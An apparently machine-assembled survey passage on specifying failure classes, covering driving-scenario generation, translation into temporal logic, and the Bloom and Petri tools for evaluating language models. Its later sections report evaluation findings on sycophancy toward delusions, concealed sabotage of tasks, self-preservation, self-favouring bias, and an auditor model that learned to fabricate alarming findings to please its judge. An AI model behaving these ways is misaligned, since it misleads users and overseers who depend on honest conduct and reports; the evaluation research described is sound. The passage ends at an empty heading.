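*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single failure and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The aim is to produce variants of the failure that engineers can rerun after each software update to check whether the problem is gone. A variant might change the weather or move a vehicle, but it has to fail for the same reason as the original, not just end in another collision.

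A language model reads the scenario, the recorded failure and the events just before it, and drafts a "root-cause pattern" with four parts: the road users and objects involved, how they interact, what the failure looks like, and what must stay the same in any variant. The model then proposes variants in general terms, and fixed rules convert them into exact positions and settings. After the simulation, human reviewers decide whether the original mechanism is still there.

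The failures came from DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly alters driving scenarios. It ran the open-source driving software Autoware 1,000 times and recorded 169 failures. Cao and colleagues chose 30 of these and gave them to six language models. For comparison, they also gave the models a plain prompt with only a summary of the scene and the type of failure. In one case, the car had originally collided with a road user in its path. The root-cause pattern led to another such collision, while the plain prompt led to a scenario in which the car ran a red light.

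Each method produced 180 variants, one for each pairing of a failure with a model. Two doctoral students took part in the review.

| Reviewers' judgement | Bug2Scenario | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, clearly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Partly preserved, or borderline | 34 | 27 |
| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |

On the strict measure, the success rates were 36% and 29%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Including borderline cases gives 55% and 44% (p = 0.011). The second result is probably less certain than it looks, because the test treats the 180 pairs as independent although they come from only 30 failures. It also depends on the borderline category, which relies most on the reviewers' judgement, and the paper doesn't say that they were blinded to which method produced each variant.

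The benefit varied with the type of failure. The strict count rose from 32 to 43 out of 108 for failures that involved a red light, but fell from 11 to 8 out of 72 for those that involved a collision. These groups overlap and the collision numbers are small, but there is no sign that the pattern helped reproduce collisions, which matter most for safety.

The "root cause" here is a pattern that describes only what happened on the road, so it doesn't show whether a learned or a hand-written component was responsible. Cao and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for debugging Autoware's modules. A designer can still use the pattern as a draft failure class, since it lists which conditions are essential. Someone would have to write those conditions as checks that a program can run, because people made the final decision about every variant in this study.

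For nine of the 30 failures, no model produced a clear success at first. Cao and colleagues gave the results and the reviewers' notes back to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked for new variants. The second round solved two of the nine and the third solved one more. The fourth and fifth rounds added 72 variants and solved no more. Nobody ran the same number of new attempts without feedback, so the three successes may be due as much to the extra attempts as to the feedback. All nine failures combined several types of violation, and for some the records were inconsistent about what had gone wrong, which left the model without a clear mechanism to preserve.

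## Can a description in ordinary language be turned into a checked target?

Cao and colleagues kept their root-cause patterns in prose, so people had to judge every variant. A designer could avoid that work by having a language model turn the prose into a formula, which a monitor can apply to any number of runs. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for driving. A language model drafts a specification from the designer's description, and a type checker returns any errors for repair. A compiler turns the corrected draft into an optimisation problem whose solution is a traffic scenario. A monitor for the same specification then accepts or rejects that scenario.

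The specification describes a dangerous situation and a safe way out of it, but not how a driving system will fail. Testers find that out afterwards by running the system in the accepted scenarios.

### Why each clause has an owner

Suppose the designer asks for a cut-in, where another car (the attacker) moves into the tested car's lane a short distance ahead. The program starts from an ordinary traffic scene, called the seed, and changes how both cars move. It has to change the tested car's motion too because the finished scenario includes a safe response by that car as evidence that a crash was avoidable.

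The obvious method lets the safety goal cancel the attack. It adds a score for the danger of the cut-in to a score for the tested car's safety, then adjusts both cars to raise the total, but moving the attacker away also makes the tested car safer. When Zeng and colleagues reproduced this by letting every clause move both cars, the share of attempts that gave a valid scenario fell from 71% to 1%.

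Even if the safety score can move only the tested car, adjusting both cars together can make the attack more severe than specified. A cut-in is dangerous to a driver who hasn't reacted yet, but when the program adjusts both cars together, the tested car brakes and widens the gap, so the attacker brakes harder to close it again. In one scene from the US-101 highway, this continued until the attacker came to a standstill. In 41% of the cut-ins produced this way, a tested car that had not reacted would have hit the attacker, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

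Zeng and colleagues therefore give each clause an owner, which is the only vehicle it may change, and a list of other vehicles whose movements it may read. The main clauses for a cut-in are:

| Clause | May change | May read | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | Attacker | Tested car | Settle in the tested car's lane 1 to 15 metres ahead, and at some point leave too little room even for emergency braking |
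| Avoidable | Attacker | Tested car | On entering the lane, leave enough room for firm braking |
| No hit | Attacker | Tested car | Never touch a tested car that has not reacted |
| Observe | Attacker | – | The attack becomes visible when the attacker has moved half a metre sideways for 0.4 seconds |
| Clear | Tested car | Attacker | From 0.6 seconds after that moment, stay behind the attacker without contact |
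| Recover | Tested car | Attacker | Regain a safe following distance and keep it |

"Cut" and "avoidable" can both hold, though they seem contradictory, because they apply at different moments. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second when the attacker enters the lane 13 metres ahead. If the attacker braked hard, the tested car would need a gap of 12 metres to stop behind it with firm braking (4.5 m/s²), so "avoidable" holds. The attacker then slows to 10 metres per second. By the same calculation, the tested car would now need a gap of 15 metres even with emergency braking (8 m/s²), and the actual gap has shrunk below 13, so "cut" holds too.

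### From a draft to an accepted scenario

The type checker applies five rules to a draft:

1. It uses only known quantities, and its time windows fit within the scenario.
2. Every clause has an owner that the program may change, and lists the other vehicles it reads.
3. The tested car's clauses don't depend on the attacker before the attack is visible.
4. It contains an attack that is not already present in the seed.
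5. Its thresholds for speed and acceleration are physically possible.

A clause requiring the tested car to keep clear of the attacker from the start would break the third rule, because the car would have to respond to an attack it could not yet detect. The checker reports the clause and the rule it breaks, and the language model gets up to three rounds to correct the draft.

The compiler then works in stages. It first solves for the attacker's path while the tested car keeps its original path, then fixes the attacker's path and solves for the tested car's response. Each stage looks for the smallest change to the seed that satisfies the owner's clauses, guided by a smoothed version of their robustness. If a clause still fails the exact monitor, the solver quadruples that clause's weight and tries again, so the designer never sets these weights. Candidates may violate the specification during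 the search, but a final result that violates it is rejected.

### Avoidability as a condition

Xiao and colleagues judged whether a crash was avoidable by replaying it with a careful driver, while Zeng and colleagues make avoidability a condition on the scenario itself. A scenario is avoidable if a physically possible path exists for the tested car that follows the seed until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible, then stays on the road without touching any other road user. Being hit from behind by another vehicle does not count against the car.

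The generated response is an example of such a path, but the solver finds it using the attacker's exact future actions, which a real driver doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed response that only brakes in its lane. It avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main test and never had to brake harder than 2 m/s².

The scenarios were also mild, because the method looks for the smallest change that creates a threat, and that usually creates a small threat. In the lead-vehicle braking scenarios on one dataset, half needed braking of no more than 0.5 m/s², which is barely noticeable. The designer can require more severe scenarios by adding a minimum severity to the attack clause. At the highest setting, the median braking needed rose to 2 m/s², but valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 in 100 attempts because fewer scenes allowed an attack that was both severe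 and avoidable.

### Results with specifications written by hand

The main test used recorded traffic from the nuScenes and CommonRoad collections, with 100 cut-in cases and 100 lead-vehicle braking cases from each. Programs that share no code with the specification checked whether each scenario was valid, meaning that the threat was real, the generated response avoided a collision, and the attacker stayed on the road and clear of other traffic. The comparison method was a hand-written weighted sum, with weights the team tuned for each scenario type.

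| Valid scenarios (%) | CommonRoad cut-in | CommonRoad braking | nuScenes cut-in | nuScenes braking | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-typed specification | 52 | 90 | 69 | 73 | 71 |
| Tuned weighted sum | 38 | 62 | 63 | 67 | 57 |

Owners and stages help, with an overall gain of 0.14 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.18), but this result doesn't test translation from ordinary language, because the team wrote the specifications themselves. They also set the thresholds by hand, using trial scenes. The same method did much worse on the harder scenario types, with valid rates of 13% on nuScenes for a car turning across the tested car's path and 15% for a crossing pedestrian.

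The monitor accepted 204 of the 400 results, and the judges accepted 203 of those. The exception was a cut-in on CommonRoad that failed only a separate check of whether the paths were drivable. The monitor also rejected 81 scenarios that the judges considered valid. The agreement on accepted scenarios is good evidence that the monitor computes what its designers intended. But the same team wrote the judges with the same intentions, so the agreement can't show whether another designer would mean the same thing by "cut-in".

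Two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, then drove through 100 valid scenarios from each collection. They failed, by causing a collision or leaving the road, in 6% to 18% of these scenarios, compared with 0% to 4% of the unedited seeds. Severity had a large effect on these rates. At the highest severity setting, Flow Planner failed in 42% of the nuScenes braking scenarios, compared with 13% of the default versions.

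Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned Diffusion Planner on 1,121 generated scenarios mixed with its original training data. Its failure rate on difficult test scenarios was 34.0%, compared with 36.8% after fine-tuning on the original data alone and 40.5% after fine-tuning on the original data plus the unedited seeds. The 2.8-point improvement over the original data alone probably overstates the benefit, because they chose test scenarios that the planner trained without generated data had failed or nearly failed.

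Changing one clause had a larger effect. When the response in the training scenarios had to stay 1.5 seconds behind the attacker, the failure rate fell to 26.7%. Weighted-sum scenarios with a similar 1.5-second term lowered it to 21.7%, so the gain came from teaching the planner to keep its distance, not from the role-typed method. Both planners also drove more cautiously in ordinary traffic.

### Results with drafted specifications

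Six language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, drafted specifications from descriptions of official pre-crash types. The type checker rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts, including 61 that could not run at all. Without correction, the rejected drafts would have produced 3 valid scenarios. After repair they produced 15, so the checker was useful, but most of the repaired drafts still failed.

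Of the 698 attempts, 152 (22%) gave a valid scenario, compared with 100 when the same language models wrote scoring code for an optimiser instead of specifications. The comparison the team had fixed in advance showed a smaller advantage of 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 14, so the benefit of specifications over code is uncertain. The two versions also used different solving procedures.

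Most of the drafting errors were errors of meaning. The solver could not satisfy a clause about staying on the road in 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached it. Typically, the draft required a turning or crossing vehicle to stay within the tested car's road from the start, when that vehicle was still on another road. Such a clause passes all five rules because it uses a known quantity, has the right owner and sets a possible threshold.

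Errors of this kind can also make the monitor reject good scenarios. Zeng and colleagues show six scenarios from drafted specifications. All six satisfied the independent judges, but the monitors rejected three for breaking the mistaken road clauses at junctions.

Of the 37 US pre-crash types, 16 could be expressed with the available data, and Zeng and colleagues' system produced at least one valid scenario for 11. Those 11 types account for 46.9% of crashes. But only 38 of 304 attempts succeeded, and four of the types had only one valid scenario. The team also decided which scenarios were valid using judges it wrote for each type, rather than the monitors in the drafted specifications. A designer with a new type of scenario would have no such judge, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how often a drafted specification's monitor accepted the wrong kind of scenario.

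### Letting people choose the reward

A designer can instead check a drafted target by having people watch what it produces. In AED, a system by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a language model (GPT-4o) describes a type of accident and writes six reward functions for it. AED then uses reinforcement learning to train a group of adversarial cars on each reward. A person watches videos of the results and keeps the reward that causes the most accidents of that type in which the tested car is at fault.

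The chosen reward still produces other types of accident. To penalise these unwanted runs, AED trains an additional reward model on pairs of runs, one showing the intended accident and the other showing something else. In one example, the target was a collision caused by the tested car changing lanes to the left. With only the language model's reward, this happened in 36.67% of runs, while 62.33% ended in accidents that were not the car's fault or did not qualify for other reasons. With the additional model, the target accident occurred in 88.89% of runs.

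Qiu and colleagues tested two planning algorithms and one learned policy in a simple driving simulator with two or three adversarial cars. They measured effectiveness as the share of runs that ended in the intended type of accident with the tested car at fault. The baseline was VDARS, which uses one reward written by experts.

On a highway, AED was more effective in all 18 comparisons. For left lane changes with one planner, for example, its rate was 100% against 34%. On a roundabout, its rates ranged from 0% to 24%, and VDARS did better in 4 of 18 comparisons. In the worst of these, AED caused rear-end collisions in 3.33% of runs and VDARS in 13.90%. Qiu and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they say that AED consistently achieves the highest rates.

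AED received a different target in each of three rounds of training (left lane change, right lane change and rear-end), while VDARS used the same reward every time. Over those rounds, AED found close to three types of accident and VDARS found only one or two. This shows that AED can find types of accident that somebody has listed, but not that it can discover unlisted ones.

AED's human check catches some errors that a type checker misses, since a person can see that a video shows the wrong accident. The check also takes a lot of compute, because each accident type needs six training runs of 10 million steps before anyone can compare the rewards. AED's target ends up partly in reward code and partly in a trained network, so the designer has no short formula to read or reuse.

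### How accurate is translation into temporal logic?

Language models now translate short requirements well. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two frontier models on translation into linear temporal logic, counting a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. They also built a small translator that runs on a robot and picks symbols from a fixed list.

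| Correct translations (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shapes | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

The small translator can only produce well-formed formulas, yet a third of its nested formulas were wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a wider gap on another test, where 93.7% of outputs were well formed but only 27.8% were correct. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a wrong formula that looked right because it resembled the usual "if this, then that" pattern, but it was true under different conditions from the requirement.

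Signal temporal logic adds numbers and more opportunities for translation errors. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots", which a translator has to convert into seconds, metres and metres per second. Their program leaves this arithmetic to ordinary software tools. Phrases such as "rises above" are harder, because they can mean either that a value is above a limit or that it crosses the limit at that moment. Ye and Yin found that, on 500 requirements written by experts, the best model's first translation was correct 89% of the time, and a newer generation of models did no better.

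A formula also has to use the tested system's own signals. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, got the logical structure right every time on three tests. Lang2LTL's accuracy fell to between 39% and 74% when each signal also had to match the system's vocabulary.

### What happens with real rules?

Some apparent translation errors are really ambiguities in the original instruction. If a robot is told "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there" and visits B, then A, then B again, it may or may not have obeyed. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, found that the answer keys of two common benchmarks consistently allow the early visit to B, although the instruction is ambiguous on this point. In another benchmark, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data.

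The program NeuroSTAR uses disagreements between translations to find mistakes. Two language models each translate the original text at two settings, producing four formulas. The program converts these into automata, simple machines that accept or reject sequences of events, and uses them to find sequences that one formula allows and another forbids. A judge model classifies these sequences by whether they fit the original text, and the translating models revise their formulas.

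On the four benchmarks with errors and duplicates removed, NeuroSTAR was correct on 75.8% to 94.1% of items. Also removing the ambiguous items raised its score from 75.8% to 100% on one benchmark and from 87.8% to 96.4% on another. The same models, given a few examples and no comparison step, scored 97.4% and 93.4% on these two benchmarks, so the models themselves account for most of the accuracy.

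Saha and colleagues then applied NeuroSTAR to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law. The sections average 273 words, compared with 9 for a typical benchmark item. The four initial translations were equivalent to one another for 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the benchmark items. There were no reference answers, so the team generated one short sequence that violated each final formula and asked reviewers whether it also broke the law. Most reviewers said yes for 89 of the 106 formulas.

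Passing the reviewers' test is a necessary condition for a correct formula, but a weak one. The program reduced a section on aggressive driving, which covers speeding, following too closely and other acts, to "always not aggressive driving". Its vocabulary included a signal with that name, which somebody would still have to define. A sequence in which the car drives aggressively clearly breaks the law, so this formula would pass the test even though it omits the specific acts a tester needs to know. Missing vocabulary was the main limitation that Saha and colleagues found, and it also caused the program to drop distances and speeds.

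### What does a type check guarantee?

A type check guarantees that a specification has a definite meaning and obeys the checker's rules. It can't show that the designer intended that meaning, because the checker doesn't compare the formula with the description. Suppose a designer asks for a car that "cuts in dangerously close", meaning a gap of up to 10 metres, but the draft specification allows up to 40. Both limits are physically possible, so the checker would accept either.

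The monitor doesn't help with this because it applies the same formula, so it would mark the 40-metre cut-in as satisfying the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a formal checker using a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan, and describes provably correct translation as an open problem.

A formula has to be checked against something outside it. The plain-language restatements in Ye and Yin's program make errors easier to find. On 400 cases, models that compared a requirement directly with an STL formula agreed with experts 92.8% or 94.4% of the time, while a check based on the restatement agreed 99.5% of the time. With corrections from an automated judge, the strongest models reached 98.0% to 99.2% accuracy. The best of them stayed at about 90% when told only that its formula was wrong, so the gain came from being told what was wrong. A human designer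 can give that kind of correction only after noticing the error, and people tend to approve formulas they should reject.

Designers can also look at runs, but they need to see rejected runs as well as accepted ones. Accepted runs can show that a class is too wide, but not that it is too narrow, because the runs it wrongly excludes are not among them. Zeng and colleagues' road clauses were too narrow. A tester who saw only the monitor's verdicts might conclude that the scenario was impossible, even though some rejected runs showed the turn the designer had described.

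## How is a failure class stated and measured for a language model?

A driving monitor can reject a cut-in at 40 metres because the simulator records every position. Conversations rarely contain comparable measurements. If the failure class is "the model encourages a user's delusion", for example, no number in the transcript rises with the degree of encouragement. A program that counted enthusiastic words would flag a model that praises someone's cooking, and would miss one that calmly asks a user who reports hearing voices what else the voices have said.

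A program can check for some language-model failures directly, such as an agent deleting a file, a reply containing a password, or code failing when run. There is no such check for flattery, manipulation or political bias, so testers describe the failure class in ordinary language and a judge model scores how well each transcript fits the description.

The written description and the judge together specify the failure class. The judge's part of the specification includes which model it is, its instructions, and what score counts as a failure. Two judges can apply the same description differently, so replacing the judge can change which transcripts belong to the class, just as rewriting the code for "visible" would change which runs belong to the braking class.

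### From a description to a score

Bloom is an open-source program that Anthropic released in December 2025 for measuring one named behaviour at a time. The tester writes a seed, a configuration file containing a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, the model to use at each stage, and settings such as conversation length (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025).

One of their test cases is delusional sycophancy. By their definition, this occurs when an AI "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs" instead of bringing the user back to reality or suggesting suitable help. Their seed adds two real examples of sycophancy about health, sets the length at five turns, and switches off the tested model's reasoning. Bloom then goes through four stages:

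1. **Understanding.** A language model reads the description and examples, and writes a fuller account of what the behaviour is, how it comes about and why it matters. Later stages receive this account, which keeps them on the subject and makes them less likely to refuse their part.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each specifies a situation, a simulated user, and a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the tested model receives before the conversation. One scenario might involve a user who believes they can communicate with their pet by telepathy.
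3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and adapts each message to the tested model's last reply. The conversation ends at the turn limit, or earlier if the behaviour appears.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. Another model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole set.

In the telepathy scenario, a tested model should score low if it explains why telepathy is impossible and asks how the user has been sleeping, and high if it suggests exercises for strengthening the signal.

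The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. It can rank models differently from the average score. For example, a model that always scores 6 has an elicitation rate of zero and an average of 6, while a model that scores 7 half the time and 1 otherwise has a rate of 50% and an average of 4. The threshold strictly determines what counts as a failure, whereas the description only loosely guides the ideation and rollout stages, since many of the resulting conversations turn out harmless.

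Unlike a formula, the definition of delusional sycophancy is also ambiguous. "Mirrors or validates and exacerbates" could mean that mirroring a belief is enough, or that the reply must also make the belief worse. If a model says "that sounds like a special bond" and moves on, its reply belongs to the class under the first reading but perhaps not under the second. Unless the tester specifies which reading applies, the choice is left to the judge, which may apply different readings to different transcripts.

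### The current version

Anthropic has since integrated Bloom with Petri, its broader auditing tool, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* keeps the same approach but lets the tester inspect and edit each stage's output before the conversations begin. It also has a field for scoring guidance. In the documentation's example, about a model that favours itself when it is supposed to be neutral, the judge must count any such preference, whatever justification the model gives. A similar instruction would settle the question about mirroring.

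The documentation advises testers to describe what an evaluator would observe in a transcript, along with any conditions and the specific ways the behaviour might appear. Not all the built-in descriptions follow this advice. The one for emotional bonding begins with an assistant that "secretly wants" the user to become attached to it, which no transcript can show directly. Its next sentence is more useful because it describes an assistant that steers conversations towards a strong emotional connection.

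In this version, a language model also writes the scoring rubric, with separate explanations for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. A tester who keeps the original threshold of 7 would therefore count a 7 as a failure but a 5 or 6 as a pass, even though all three scores share one explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such rubrics, reports that rubrics from one model tend to agree with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. In one study it covers, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy on difficult comparisons by an average of 27%. The rubric deserves as much scrutiny as the description, because two teams that start from the same description can measure different classes if different models write their rubrics.

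### Reading an elicitation rate

Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models: delusional sycophancy, sabotage of a long task, self-preservation, and bias in the model's own favour. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model, producing 19,200 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 filled every role except the tested model.

Anthropic reports delusional sycophancy rates of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.02 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

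Bloom invents scenarios to provoke the behaviour and then pursues it for up to five turns, so a rate of 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't mean that the model encouraged 88% of the deluded people who talked to it. The ACAS X study's figure of 18% of starting positions leading to near-collisions has the same limitation. Bloom also has no probability model of what users write, so a tester can't correct the rate by weighting each conversation.

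Even if none of Claude Opus 4.5's 300 transcripts scored 7 or more, the true rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 1%. A service with millions of users could have many such conversations.

With the sabotage rate, unlike the others, Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could pursue a harmful side goal when told to, not whether it would decide to. The system prompt in these tests gives the model such a goal and tells it to conceal it. For example, a model running an airline's booking system might be told to raise the prices of certain flights. A low rate can therefore mean that the model refused or that it tried and failed.

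### Can Bloom recognise a model with a known fault?

Nobody knows the true rate at which an ordinary model shows a behaviour, so Gupta and colleagues set up models for which they knew what behaviour to expect. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a system prompt describing one of ten odd habits, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and compared it with the same model without the prompt. The models that played the user and judged the transcripts could not see the description of the habit. The researchers ran 50 conversations with each version and repeated this three times.

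Bloom distinguished the altered model from its baseline for nine of the ten habits, with or without example transcripts. The altered model defended objects in around 70% of transcripts, up from almost 0% for the baseline, and deferred to users who were wrong in 43–45%, up from about 0%.

The exception was self-promotion. With examples, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the altered one about 57%. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, which left no difference to detect. That is plausible, but they looked for an explanation only after seeing the result. The habit itself may also have been a poor test. Meridian Labs' documentation includes a self-promotion system prompt that specifies only a subtle bias, limited to borderline cases. If the experiment used similar wording, it may have limited the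 altered model's self-promotion as much as it encouraged it. The judge may instead have counted ordinary confidence as self-promotion, in which case the class needed a tighter description.

The nine successes are good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong, consistent habit. But Gupta and colleagues used the same description to alter each model and to set up its test. A habit that arises by accident in training won't match a tester's description as closely, and may appear only in situations that the ideation model doesn't generate.

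### Does the judge agree with people?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the transcripts in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Judge model | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
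| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table shows how much the results depend on the judge. It doesn't show that Claude models are better judges in general, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by correcting the mistakes of Claude models and not those of the other models.

The 0.86 is also imprecise, since with only 40 transcripts a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.92. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, an average of just over three each, so the figure can't establish how well the judge detects delusional sycophancy. The team chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which probably made them easier to order than a typical batch.

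A rank correlation can't validate a threshold either. Suppose people score four transcripts 9, 8, 7 and 3, and a judge scores them 7, 6, 5 and 1. The rank correlation is 1, but with a threshold of 7, the elicitation rate is 75% by the human scores and 25% by the judge's. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two ends. This is more relevant to the elicitation rate than the correlation is, although a small disagreement can still move transcripts near 7 across the threshold.

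Judges also scored the same transcripts five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied considerably, especially on self-preservation. A stable judge makes a rate easier to reproduce, but it can repeat the same mistake every time.

### What 2026 studies add about judges

Later studies give more support for using judges to compare models than for trusting their verdicts on single transcripts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 responses and found a correlation of 0.60 for how guarded a response was, but only 0.14 for how deferential it was, which is close to what a sycophancy judge assesses. Agreement improved substantially when ratings were averaged for each tested model, reaching 0.78 for guardedness. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*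 (2026) also cautions that aggregate agreement is weak evidence that people and judges find the same cases difficult. A stress tester needs individual verdicts, because an engineer fixing a failure starts from a particular transcript.

In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), human raters and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 50 scenarios on a five-point scale. Their scores were within a point for 84% of the scenarios, but they agreed on whether the model had passed, failed or was borderline for only 70%. The sample was deliberately difficult, with 30 borderline cases. The judge and the raters often gave different reasons for similar scores. When a model did well, the judge missed more than a third of the good points that most raters had identified. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a different reason may be wrong on a scenario where the two reasons lead to different verdicts.

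A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges were fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence but unreliable on flawed advice about regulated subjects such as finance. Different judges often disagreed about the same output, and a change of language or style could alter a judge's consistency. Delusional sycophancy seems closer to bad advice than to violence, because a gentle, well-phrased reply can be harmful.

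More specific instructions help a judge agree with human labels. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 236 responses. The best judge agreed with the labels 95.3% of the time with criteria written for each prompt, and 87.3% of the time with a general safety prompt, a difference of 19 responses. This suggests writing criteria for each scenario in Bloom. The criteria for the telepathy scenario, for example, would state which replies count as playing along.

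A tester can also add a judge model from another company. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) does this because earlier research found that single judges can be biased towards their own model. Bloom's published comparison may have the same bias, since its judge was a Claude model and Claude models had the lowest rates overall. But the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave itself a self-preservation rate of 0.85, one of the higher figures Anthropic reports.

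Judge scores become less trustworthy when a program optimises them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models and rewarded it according to how concerning a judge found the results. The investigator learned to fabricate alarming findings. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and half of the training used models with nothing to find. The same risk applies to any search that optimises a judge's score as falsification optimises robustness, because a judge can be misled into giving a high score, whereas robustness is computed exactly from the run.

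### A rate belongs to its configuration

The models that write and conduct the conversations also affect the result. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Allowing web search made the questions more neutral, and including charged examples led to charged questions on both sides. A tested model could therefore look more or less biased depending on which model wrote the questions.

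Another experiment changed only the model that played the user and kept the scenarios and the judge fixed. One altered model was supposed to become peppier as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the user, it scored on average only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points higher with the other user models. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the altered model was almost normal.

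Test settings can change which model looks worse, as well as the size of the rates. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by bias in their own favour under different settings. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if there is no overall agreement.

| Setting varied | Kendall's W | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts | 0.66 | 0.02 |
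| Length of conversation | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning effort of Bloom's own models | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in almost every configuration, but the order of the other three depended heavily on how much reasoning Bloom's models did. Anthropic described the rankings as "largely consistent" in its announcement, which overstates how consistent they were when the amount of reasoning changed.

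Longer conversations generally lowered this bias, because the tested model had a chance to reconsider its first answer. More reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4 also lowered it, mainly because the model noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own work. Fairer judging could have lowered the rate by the same amount, so a tester has to read transcripts to know what changed.

Results still vary within one configuration because Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs. When Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times, the scenarios with very high or very low average scores were stable, but those in the middle varied between repeats. The published error bars come from three runs with the same seed, so they cover this kind of variation but not the choice of models and settings, which can matter far more. Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who quotes a Bloom rate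 should also quote its seed.

### Petri looks for behaviours nobody has named

Bloom can measure only what a tester thought to describe. Petri, which Anthropic released two months earlier, explores more widely. The tester writes seed instructions, each a short paragraph describing a situation to investigate. Each Petri seed covers a single scenario, whereas a Bloom seed configures the whole test. An auditor model uses the paragraph to play a user, write a system prompt and simulate tools, and a judge scores the conversation on many dimensions. If the tested model resists, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach, much as Go-Explore returns to an earlier point in a simulation.

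Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents the current version, which differs from the current Bloom as follows.

| | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Source of scenarios | The tester, or more than 170 built-in seeds | A language model, working from one description |
| What the judge scores | Up to 38 built-in dimensions, or the tester's own | The named behaviour, plus realism and awareness of being tested |
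| Rewinding the conversation | On by default | Off by default |
| Default turn limit | 30 | 15 |
| Main use | Finding transcripts that show something worrying | Estimating how often one behaviour occurs |

Rewinding helps the auditor find a failure but makes the measured failure rate unreliable, because the auditor gets several attempts and may keep only the one that worked. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that Petri's average scores also depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and that this number is "largely arbitrary". For example, adding 50 seeds about spreadsheets would lower every model's average sycophancy score even though the models' behaviour had not changed.

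Comparisons between models are more meaningful. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with two auditors and had judges from three companies score every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well, and both did better than the other models. This makes it less likely that Claude's good results in Bloom were due only to bias in the Claude judge.

Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri first to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure it. This partly answers the objection that testing for a named failure misses unexpected ones, although Petri's seeds and scoring dimensions also come from people's ideas about what might go wrong.

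### When the model suspects a test

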